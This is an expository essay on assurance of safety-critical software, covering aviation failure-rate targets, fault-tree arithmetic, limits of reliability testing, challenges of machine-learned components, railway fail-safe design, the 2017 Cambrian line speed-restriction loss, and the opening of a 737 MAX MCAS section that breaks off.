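# Predictable failure modes and bounded behaviour as assurance requirements for safety-critical software

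## What safety assurance asks of software, and why testing alone cannot supply it

Software is safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Such software moves the control surfaces of airliners, applies the brakes of trains, shuts down nuclear reactors and steers driverless cars. Before it enters service, its maker normally has to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that the system it belongs to is safe enough. Safety assurance is the work of making that argument and collecting the evidence for it. In many industries this work produces a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

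The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The tolerated level varies with the setting and is very low in commercial aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

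A safety argument needs exact terms for failure. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a train running faster than the line allows. A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a part or function can go wrong. A speed sensor, for example, can give no reading, a late reading or a wrong one, and the remedies differ. A train can brake whenever the reading is missing, because standing still is usually a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter after a failure without causing harm. But a wrong reading that looks plausible does not trigger braking. An airliner at cruising height cannot stop, so it must keep flying on whatever still works. A *fallback* is the planned response when normal operation can no longer be trusted. In automated driving, it ends in a "minimal risk condition", such as a halt at the side of the road.

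The safety argument therefore needs a list of the ways the system can fail and a limit on the effects of each failure. A system has *bounded behaviour* if it stays within stated limits on output, time, memory or effect, even after something has failed.

### From a hazard to a permitted rate

Civil aviation has an unusually explicit procedure for deriving a numerical requirement from a hazard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft design, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one way for the maker of a large aeroplane to show that the aeroplane's systems comply. The maker begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, taking account of the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could do about it. Each result is called a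 "failure condition", and its severity determines how often the FAA will allow it to occur.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
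| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a false command from a system that moves a control surface could make the aircraft uncontrollable. The FAA normally classes any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, so the false command must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Losing the warning that tells the crew about a failure is also a failure condition, and it counts as major unless the maker can show otherwise.

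A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, regardless of its probability. The maker must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however reliable its record. The FAA exempts only failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, and it forbids using probability to make that judgement.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they guessed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an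 equal share, which came to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of meeting such a failure at least once.

### Failure modes, fault trees and one calculation

After fixing the permitted rate, engineers must show that the design meets it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component or function can fail and trace the effects of each failure on the system and then on the aircraft. In a fault tree, they start with one failure condition at the top and work down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The failure mode analysis often supplies the events at the bottom of the tree.

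Consider a control function with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. The event at the top of the tree is the failure of both channels in the same hour. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies them:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic condition. Now suppose that one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that strikes both channels together, such as a surge in a shared power supply or a leak that soaks both boxes. This is a *common-cause failure*: one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. It enters the tree as a second branch, through an OR gate:

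0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The second branch is so much larger than the first that the function fails a thousand times as often as the independent calculation implied and a hundred times as often as the limit allows, although each channel on its own still fails once in 100,000 hours. To get the shared branch down to 10⁻⁹, the engineers would have to show that no more than one channel failure in 10,000 has a common cause.

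The FAA defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. If two channels have an unexamined common cause, the failure of both counts as a single failure, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies. The maker therefore has to look for shared causes by examining equipment mounted close together, outside events such as bird strikes and lightning, and mistakes in specification or maintenance that could affect both channels.

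How long a failure can go unnoticed also matters, because a backup that has already failed offers no protection. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the guidance, took effect in September 2024 and tightened the treatment of such latent failures. One worked example in the guidance pairs an active failure, with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours, with a latent one that can persist for 1,000 hours and so has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The design does not comply, even though the product of the two probabilities, 10⁻⁹, looks acceptable. The FAA requires the probability that the latent failure is already present to be no more than one in a thousand, and here it is four in a thousand.

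The tree has no branch for a failure mode that nobody listed. If both channels can freeze on an old but plausible value at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and no engineer thought of this, the true failure rate is ten times the 10⁻⁷ in the tree, but the calculated figure stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini discuss accounting for this gap by assigning a probability to the assumption that the list is complete. If a cautious analyst supposes that the system fails whenever this assumption is false, even a one-in-a-million doubt about the list outweighs a calculated 10⁻⁹.

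The FAA warns that analysis of components usually covers only their dominant failure modes, so it can miss others, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to detect it. The FAA also accepts that nobody can list every failure of every part in modern microcircuits. Engineers can often list failures by function instead. For example, the software of a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden wind changes ahead, may be complicated, but its possible failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. If engineers are unsure which internal faults cause which of these failures, they can assume that every fault causes the worst one.

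### Why standards grade the work and give the code no failure rate

The 10⁻⁵ in the example describes *random failure*, which comes from physical wear or chance. Engineers can estimate its rate by counting how many units fail in service. Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, observed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that its faults are present from the first day and remain throughout the life of the system. Each is a *systematic fault*, a mistake in specification, design, code or training that causes failure whenever its trigger occurs. Failures still look random from outside because the triggering inputs arrive unpredictably. In that sense software can have a failure rate, but the rate applies to a program in a particular environment and may be quite different in another.

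Redundancy loses most of its value against such faults. If both channels in the example run the same program, an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too, and the share of software failures that are common-cause rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different versions and let them vote, but its calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that if three versions each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion executions. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Part of the explanation is that some inputs are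 harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Moderate testing cannot show whether a better set of versions would fail independently. If each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of the hoped-for 10⁻¹⁰, a tester could run the system for 100 years and most likely see no coincident failures.

Regulators have responded by setting *integrity levels*, which grade how rigorous development must be by how severe a failure would be. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), from E up to A, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic. Rail and general industry use safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 up to 4, and road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A up to D. Higher levels require more reviews, more testing and tighter limits on design.

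DO-178C, the industry document accepted as guidance for airborne software, calls for traceability and structural coverage, among other things. Traceability means that developers can follow each requirement down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the most critical airborne software needs "modified condition/decision coverage". The tests must drive every decision in the code to each of its outcomes, and every condition within a decision to each of its values. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "deploy if the wheels are turning and the lever is armed", three tests suffice, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them false.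 A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. Code that no requirement-based test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

None of this yields a failure rate, and DO-178C does not claim to provide one. The standard gives no guidance on reliability prediction. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini described the same policy more sharply when it appeared in an earlier edition of the standard. They said that a very low failure probability is necessary but nobody can prove it, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

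Their complaint is persuasive. Good practice plausibly reduces the number of faults, but a National Academies report on dependable software warns that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, the main industrial standard, still did not agree on what they could justifiably claim about a finished system after following the practices for a given SIL.

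### Bounds on how the code runs

Some faults lie in how a program runs, whatever it is meant to compute. A loop that never ends produces no output. If a program requests more memory while running, there may be none left. Designers can forbid the constructs that make such behaviour hard to rule out.

The usual restrictions are severe by the standards of ordinary programming. Every loop has a fixed maximum number of passes, so a search through 200 waypoints stops after 200 passes even if it finds no match. Programmers may not use recursion, in which a routine calls itself, because the depth of the calls can depend on the data and the calls can overflow the memory set aside for them. They reserve all memory at the start, so an engineer can compare the total with the memory available on the chip. Goodloe notes that such rules narrow what designers can build but make assurance tractable.

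Bounded loops and a ban on recursion also make timing calculable. Every path through the program then has a finite length, so an analyst can work out its *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long the code can take on a given processor. A control program that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each cycle. If the worst-case times of its tasks add up to 14 milliseconds, every cycle will finish on time. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, concedes that some processors allow no such guarantee, and argues that engineers should then choose a more predictable processor rather than rely on statistics. Kästner works for a firm that sells timing-analysis tools and so has an interest in this advice, but it is sound where a predictable processor can do the job.

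Partitioning extends the bounds to several programs that share a computer. The operating system and hardware give each program its own memory region and processor time slots. If a cabin-display program overruns, it loses the processor at the end of its slot, and the flight-control program starts on schedule with its data intact.

These limits reduce many unknown causes of failure to one known failure mode with a planned response. No programmer can foresee every mistake that might delay a task, but a simple timer can detect the delay whatever its cause, and the system can then treat the task as having given no output. The limits cannot catch a wrong value delivered on time. For that, designers need limits on the output itself, such as the largest angle through which a function may move a control surface, or a *run-time monitor*, which is a separate, simpler function that checks another during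 operation and can overrule it.

### How long a test would have to last

Testing could make it unnecessary to examine how a program was written, but the program would have to run without failure under realistic conditions for an impractically long time.

Butler and Finelli model a program as something that receives inputs at a steady pace and has the same small chance of failing on each. The chance that it survives T hours, if it fails at a rate of λ per hour, is then e^(−λT). Now imagine that the true rate sits exactly at the permitted limit. The program could still get through the test by luck, with probability e^(−λT). A tester who wants confidence C that the rate is below the limit must go on until that probability has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for T gives the number of failure-free hours:

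T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence the top line is almost exactly 3.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | The same in years, on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 |

Running many copies side by side divides the time, but a thousand copies would still need 342 years to reach the bottom row.

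Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, and test inputs that match those of real operation in kind and frequency, including rare ones. It also assumes that every wrong output is detected and that no failures occur during the test. A single failure raises the test time required for 10⁻⁹ to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the engineers accept the failure and leave the program unchanged. If they repair the fault, they have a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

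Engineers can track how a program improves as they remove its faults and project the trend forward, but the testing would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six small programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as six bugs were removed. Extending the trend to the reliability required of a flight-control system, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

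Some systems need less testing to show that they are reliable enough. A nuclear shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand. British nuclear guidance of the time treated 10⁻⁴ as the best that anyone could assume for software. Demonstrating that level with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 simulated demands without failure, which is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The 1993 papers do not contradict this. Littlewood and Strigini later complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical ceiling they never proposed, and they accepted that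 cheaper computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. The main weaknesses are then the test equipment and the question of whether the mechanism that judges the outputs is trustworthy.

### What earlier evidence can contribute

A tester who has no other evidence needs the 3 billion hours. In practice, every tester has at least some, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new observations, to see how much it can help.

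An assessor with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next ten is therefore about 1 per cent, which no airline would accept. Prior knowledge improves the result only if it is strong. An assessor who has tested a program for just a thousand hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million without a failure only by having more or less believed this before the test.

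A small calculation shows the same thing for the 10⁻⁹ target. Suppose an assessor is initially 90 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, and that if it does contain one, its failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the unacceptable rate that testing takes longest to expose. By Bayes' rule, about 750 million failure-free hours would raise the assessor's confidence to 95 per cent. That is a quarter of the original figure but still far too long to test in practice. An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no testing, so the claim then depends entirely on what justified that initial confidence.

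A developer's record is one possible basis for confidence that software meets a required failure rate. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent, but this generously assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the old ones really achieved the required rate. Mathematical proof is a stronger basis for small programs, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong.

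In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep a role because much of the uncertainty concerns what people know rather than what the machine does. But a small doubt in that judgement can greatly weaken the claim it supports. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, but can say nothing about how it behaves otherwise. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the lowest failure probability anyone can safely claim is about one in a hundred.

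Specialists disagree about what to do with this result. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether because they think such figures invite self-deception. Others think the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ vindicates standards that never required the demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, and they seem right to do so, because a regulator who approves a system based on good practice has still judged how often it will fail, and leaving out the number only hides that judgement. They advise designing the wider system so that it does not need complex software to reach a level of reliability that cannot be demonstrated. This requires small, separate safety functions that engineers can analyse, and simple interactions between the parts.

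### What a learned component takes away

All of these methods are designed for programs that people write from requirements. A *learned component* is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour is fitted to data by machine learning. During training, an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the network gives suitable answers to a set of examples.

Some conventional assurance practices still apply to neural networks. A simple network of fixed size performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its running time and memory can be easier to bound than those of much conventional code. The problems begin with the requirements, since engineers often turn to machine learning because they do not know how to write them. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, other than gigabytes of pictures. A developer can require a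 camera system to detect pedestrians, but cannot refine that requirement step by step into the value of a particular weight, and a reviewer cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. Examples have to serve as the specification instead, and the National Academies committee observes that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves sensibly between the examples, which can be false.

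Structural coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. In conventional code, each branch implements a decision that someone intended, so tests that take every branch exercise all of those decisions. A neural network has very little branching. The nearest common equivalent is to choose test inputs that activate every neuron, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Doing so doesn't show whether the network has learned a function that nobody wanted.

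Designers can still list failure modes by function: an obstacle detector can miss an obstacle, report one that is not there, put it in the wrong place or report it late. But they no longer have an account of the conditions that cause each one. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No engineer wrote that rule, so none would have thought to list "dog in snow" as a trigger. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 exists because a system with nothing broken can work as its designers intended and still meet a situation beyond its abilities.

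Designers can restrict a system or learned component to an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. This helps only if the system can tell when it has left the domain. Recognising fog, for example, may require a camera and another learned component that makes its own errors. Surprises can also occur inside the domain, because new kinds of vehicle and object appear on roads that the designers described correctly. A network may fail to detect that an object is new because it learns the features that separated its training examples, and the object may differ from them in a feature the network never learned to register.

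With no requirements to trace and no meaningful coverage, developers rely on statistics. They hold back part of the data, test the trained network on it and report an error rate. This approach has the same limit as other statistical testing and also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is much harder to defend here. The committee recommends that developers of systems for open environments keep collecting new kinds of examples and retrain the network on them. This is sensible, but retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new examples, so the old version's failure-free hours count only as prior evidence for the new one.

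## Railway signalling: fail-safe design and the lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 2017

Railway engineers learned to control the effects of failure long before they used software. A stopped train is usually safe, so they designed equipment whose most likely failures would stop trains. In Britain they call such a failure a "right-side failure". A "wrong-side failure" leaves trains running without the protection they need.

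The track circuit, which the American inventor William Robinson patented in 1872, applies this principle to detecting trains. Insulated joints separate a section of track from its neighbours. A battery at one end feeds a small current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the coil's magnetism holds up a piece of iron that keeps a contact closed, and the signal can show "proceed". When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and most of the current flows through them instead of the relay. The iron drops under its own weight, the contact opens and the signal shows "stop".

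A flat battery, a cut wire or a bad connection to the rail also cuts off current to the relay. The section then shows as occupied when it is empty, and trains wait. Engineers do not need a complete list of what might interrupt the current, because the section shows as clear only while the relay receives it. However, rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, and the section may then show as clear with a train in it.

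### Three forms of fail-safety

A failed microchip may produce a false "proceed" as easily as a false "stop". The European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, EN 50129, therefore requires systems at the two highest integrity levels to remain safe after any single credible random hardware fault. The 2018 edition, issued by the Dutch standards body NEN as *Railway applications* (2018), allows three ways of achieving this.

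*Inherent fail-safety* relies on a single item whose credible failure modes are all harmless. The signalling relay is the classic example. EN 50129 lists about 25 ways in which a relay can fail, including contacts that weld together and a relay that does not drop when the current stops. A designer may dismiss these dangerous modes only by explaining why they cannot happen. For the relay, the explanation is that the contacts are made of a material that does not weld, gravity supplies the return force, and the mechanism cannot jam. The safety analysis may then give the dismissed modes a failure rate of zero.

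*Reactive fail-safety* also uses a single item to perform the function, but an independent check detects any dangerous fault and forces a safe state before the fault can cause harm. Suppose a computer controls a relay that needs more than 100 milliseconds to close. If the check detects a false "proceed" output and cuts it off within 100 milliseconds, the relay does not close.

*Composite fail-safety* requires at least two independent items to agree before a train may proceed. For example, two computers may each work out whether a route is clear, and the signal stays at "stop" if their answers differ. The danger is that one computer fails and the other fails too before anything detects the first failure. If each fails F times per hour, one or the other will fail first at a rate of 2F. If the system takes D hours to detect that failure and force a safe state, the chance that the second computer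 fails in the meantime is about F × D. The rate of dangerous double failures is therefore about:

2 × F² × D

If each computer has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and a failure takes one hour to detect, the pair's failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If only maintenance staff can find the failure, and they take 1,000 hours, the pair is only about ten times better than a single computer.

The permitted rate comes from a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest frequency of a given hazard that the railway will accept. Engineers divide this rate among the functions that guard against the hazard. SIL 4 covers functions whose tolerable failure rate is at least 10⁻⁹ but less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the two computers in the example would have to detect a failure and force a safe state within three minutes.

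This arithmetic covers only random faults, so a program that both computers share must still meet the SIL of the whole function. BSI published a replacement edition of the standard, *Railway Application* (2026), in May 2026. The 2018 edition still counts towards compliance with EU railway law, according to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), an entry in the Estonian standards catalogue.

### Software standards and the proved code of Paris line 14

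For many years the companion standard EN 50128 governed how signalling suppliers wrote their software. Developers turned system requirements into software requirements, then a design, and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. They then tested the code against those stages in reverse order. In 2023 EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 and merged it with the standard for software on board trains. Like its predecessor, EN 50716 prescribes methods according to the safety integrity level (SIL).

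EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The best-known railway example is line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Its supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method to develop the safety-critical software on the trains and beside the track. Engineers turned requirements written in ordinary language into an abstract mathematical model of what the software should do. The model included *invariants*, properties that must remain true after every operation. A simple invariant for a railway would be that no two trains have permission to occupy the same section at the same time.

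The engineers then added detail in steps until a tool could translate the model into the programming language Ada. At each step, software generated a list of statements to prove. Proving them showed that operations preserved the invariants and that the more detailed version did only what the more abstract one allowed. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later reported totals of 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proofs. A computer completed more than 90 per cent of the proofs automatically, and people guided it through the rest. Abrial also reported in 2006 that nobody had found a bug in the proved code in later testing or in service.

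This is impressive, even allowing for Abrial's interest in the method. Eight years of service on one line is far too little to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, so most of the confidence must come from the proofs. They establish that the detailed model agrees with the abstract one, but they cannot establish that the abstract model contains everything the railway needs, or that its assumptions about braking and track layout are true. They also don't cover the compiler or the hardware. Line 14 covered those with a form of reactive fail-safety, in which every value carries a check code and the system shuts down safely if a code is inconsistent.

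### The restart on the Cambrian lines

The Cambrian lines run through mid Wales from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. In 2011 they became the British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces lineside signals with radio messages. The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train permission to travel along a stated stretch of line and the speed limits for that stretch. A screen shows the driver the current limit, and equipment on the train enforces it.

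In 2017 the radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart. Signallers entered temporary limits at a terminal, and a separate server, called GEST, passed them to the radio block centre. Seven temporary limits were in force that October, all on the coast line to Pwllheli, on the approaches to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed what happened next in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a travel permission that it had already given up and another train now held. The radio block centre detected the conflict and restarted, as it was programmed to do in exceptional events. It gave no train permission to move during the restart. The signallers'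 screen then showed all seven temporary speed limits back in place, and at about 23:19 the signallers let the three trains in the area continue.

In fact, none of the seven speed restrictions had been restored. The next morning, three trains ran along the coast line and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02, a fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber, and its driver reported a fault with the speed display. There was no accident, but people at a crossing who first see a train when it is 170 metres away have about 20 seconds before it reaches them if it is travelling at 30 km/h, and less than eight if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

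Technicians restarted the equipment several times without success. They restored normal service at 15:50, after deleting the server's database, typing in all the limits again and sending a test train to confirm them. In the process they lost records that would have shown exactly what had failed.

### How the trains lost their protection

To find the cause, Hitachi STS, which had absorbed the supplier Ansaldo STS, built a replica of the system in a French laboratory. The server's program consisted of several threads, or parts that run side by side. One thread communicated with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the "Operation thread", passed speed limits between these two and compared the limits in force with those the signallers had entered. Hitachi's engineers reproduced the failure seen in Wales by stopping the Operation thread, and found no other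 failure that matched it.

The thread probably stopped because of a damaged record. The server stored each limit in two forms, one for the signallers and one for the radio block centre, with the same identity code on both. If a single character differed, the thread could not match the two forms at startup and stopped. A standby server was ready to take over, but it copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it could copy the damage too. RAIB could not rule out another trigger, such as electrical interference, but the weakness in the software was the same either way.

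A stopped Operation thread did no immediate harm. The radio block centre still held the correct limits and continued to send them to trains. The other two threads were still running, and every half second each confirmed that its outside connection was working. Timers would have raised an alarm if a connection had broken, but no timer monitored the Operation thread. An error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor the user manual mentioned such a message.

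The failure could have remained hidden like this for any length of time. It became dangerous when the radio block centre restarted.

| Stage | Temporary limits in the radio block centre | Signallers' screen | Effect on trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Present | Correct | Correct limits |
| Operation thread stops | Present | Old data, still correct | Correct limits |
| Radio block centre restarts | Erased | Old data, now wrong | No permission to move |
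| Signallers resume service | Missing | Old data, still wrong | Temporary limits missing |

The restart erased the temporary speed limits because the radio block centre held them in volatile memory. The server should have detected the loss and sent the limits again, but it relied on the Operation thread to do this. The radio block centre therefore operated as if no temporary limits applied.

The signallers' screen changed only when the Operation thread sent it new data. None came, so the screen still showed the seven limits with green flags, which meant they were in force. The server should also have disabled the button for resuming service if the limits did not match, but the button became available. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as instructed, and the two matched. The only visible clue was that the flags all reappeared at once, rather than one at a time as they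 normally do after a restart, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for that.

The system's safe state worked during the restart, preventing any train from moving. The danger arose when the signallers ended that state because of false information. A loss of current in a track circuit prevents a signal from showing "clear", whereas the loss of temporary speed limits from the Cambrian system allowed trains to run at full line speed.

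HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, uses a design that avoids this. According to HS1's account, passed on in a letter by Stewart (2020) of Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the line stores temporary speed limits in its interlockings, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. If an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area, which makes the railway more restrictive. Staff can also set some limits with a physical switch and padlock it in position.

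### What the designers and assessors missed

European specifications required ERTMS to keep trains within their permitted speed to SIL 4, with no exception for temporary limits. They set a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for failures that let a train exceed its safe speed or distance. The radio block centre was designed for SIL 4, but the GEST server only for SIL 2. Ansaldo relied on the signallers' check to compensate for the server's lower level.

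That check could not reveal the failure, because the screen and the upload both depended on the Operation thread. When the thread stopped, the limits were lost and the signallers could not tell from the screen. This was a common-cause failure, which EN 50129 required designers to look for. The signallers relied on the check often, because the radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year.

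Ansaldo's engineers had foreseen the failure in general terms. Their hazard log included a failure to apply or display the correct temporary limits, and they required the screen to always agree with the radio block centre. But they did not find that one thread served both functions, and RAIB could not establish why. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the program. No requirement stated that data for the screen had to take a separate path, so the programmers probably did not know this. The test meant to confirm the screen's accuracy did not cover a partial software failure.

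Formal proof might have exposed the unhandled database error, but it could not have supplied the missing requirement for a separate path. The Paris engineers would have had the same problem if their specification had left something out.

Ansaldo had based the Welsh server on one for a French high-speed line that was still in development, and it produced no separate safety case for the server as a product. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence that the French version had been fully assessed, and gave this comment its most serious rating. It closed the comment after receiving a review by the French railway company SNCF, although SNCF had done that review before the French system was complete.

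The French project later moved its temporary speed limits into memory that survives a restart, because track maintenance staff, who managed the limits from a different building, would otherwise have had to confirm them for the signallers after every restart. This also removed the hazard, but Lloyd's Register Rail and the client, Network Rail, did not know about the change. Ansaldo considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers there were already checking the screen. Network Rail had countersigned the server's safety report, and RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements properly.

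### Recommendations and repairs

Shortly after the incident, the Machynlleth control centre began requiring staff to enter every temporary limit by hand after a restart and confirm it with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second restart and an independent check of the data actually sent to the radio block centre. In March 2019 a software update removed the cause of the type of restart that occurred in 2017. A second letter under the same title (Stewart, 2021) included a statement by Network Rail that no restarts of any type had occurred in the year after the update.

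RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to write a procedure for overseeing suppliers of safety-critical software and to share the lessons of software failures more widely. It asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and to give the Cambrian lines a technical solution that met SIL 4. Both companies were to make sure technicians saved the relevant data after any future failure.

The ORR had accepted Hitachi's review of its processes by the end of 2020, largely on the basis of Hitachi's own description. When the ORR asked how Hitachi recorded its analysis of degraded operation and used it to prevent errors, Hitachi referred to its previous answer, which had described its procedures only in general terms. That is weak evidence on the point that Ansaldo had missed. Hitachi's instructions for saving data followed in early 2021.

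The new procedure for clients became an industry standard, RIS-0745-CCS, and Network Rail's licence requires it to follow the standard or an equivalent. Stewart (2023) then closed that recommendation in another letter. The standard mostly gathers existing good practice into one document, so its value depends on whether clients have staff who can apply it. For the wider lessons, the rail safety body RSSB published a library of case studies, mainly from other industries.

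Since the technical solution entered service in May 2022, the radio block centre has kept temporary speed limits in non-volatile memory, as its French counterpart does, so a restart no longer erases them. Stewart (2024), in the letter that closed the last two recommendations, reported tests showing that the 2017 failure could not recur. The case for the software's integrity rests on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which independent assessors reviewed, and the tests were not a significant part of it. Compliance with these standards had also been claimed for the original system, so the claim alone is not very reassuring. The stronger reason for confidence is that the limits no longer have to pass through the server after a restart.

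## Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control function without adequate limits

Unlike a train, an airliner cannot stop when something fails, so engineers have to limit what each flight-control function can do to the aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after a flight-control function repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was part of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that in tight turns and close to a stall, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS restored the resistance by lowering the nose slightly.

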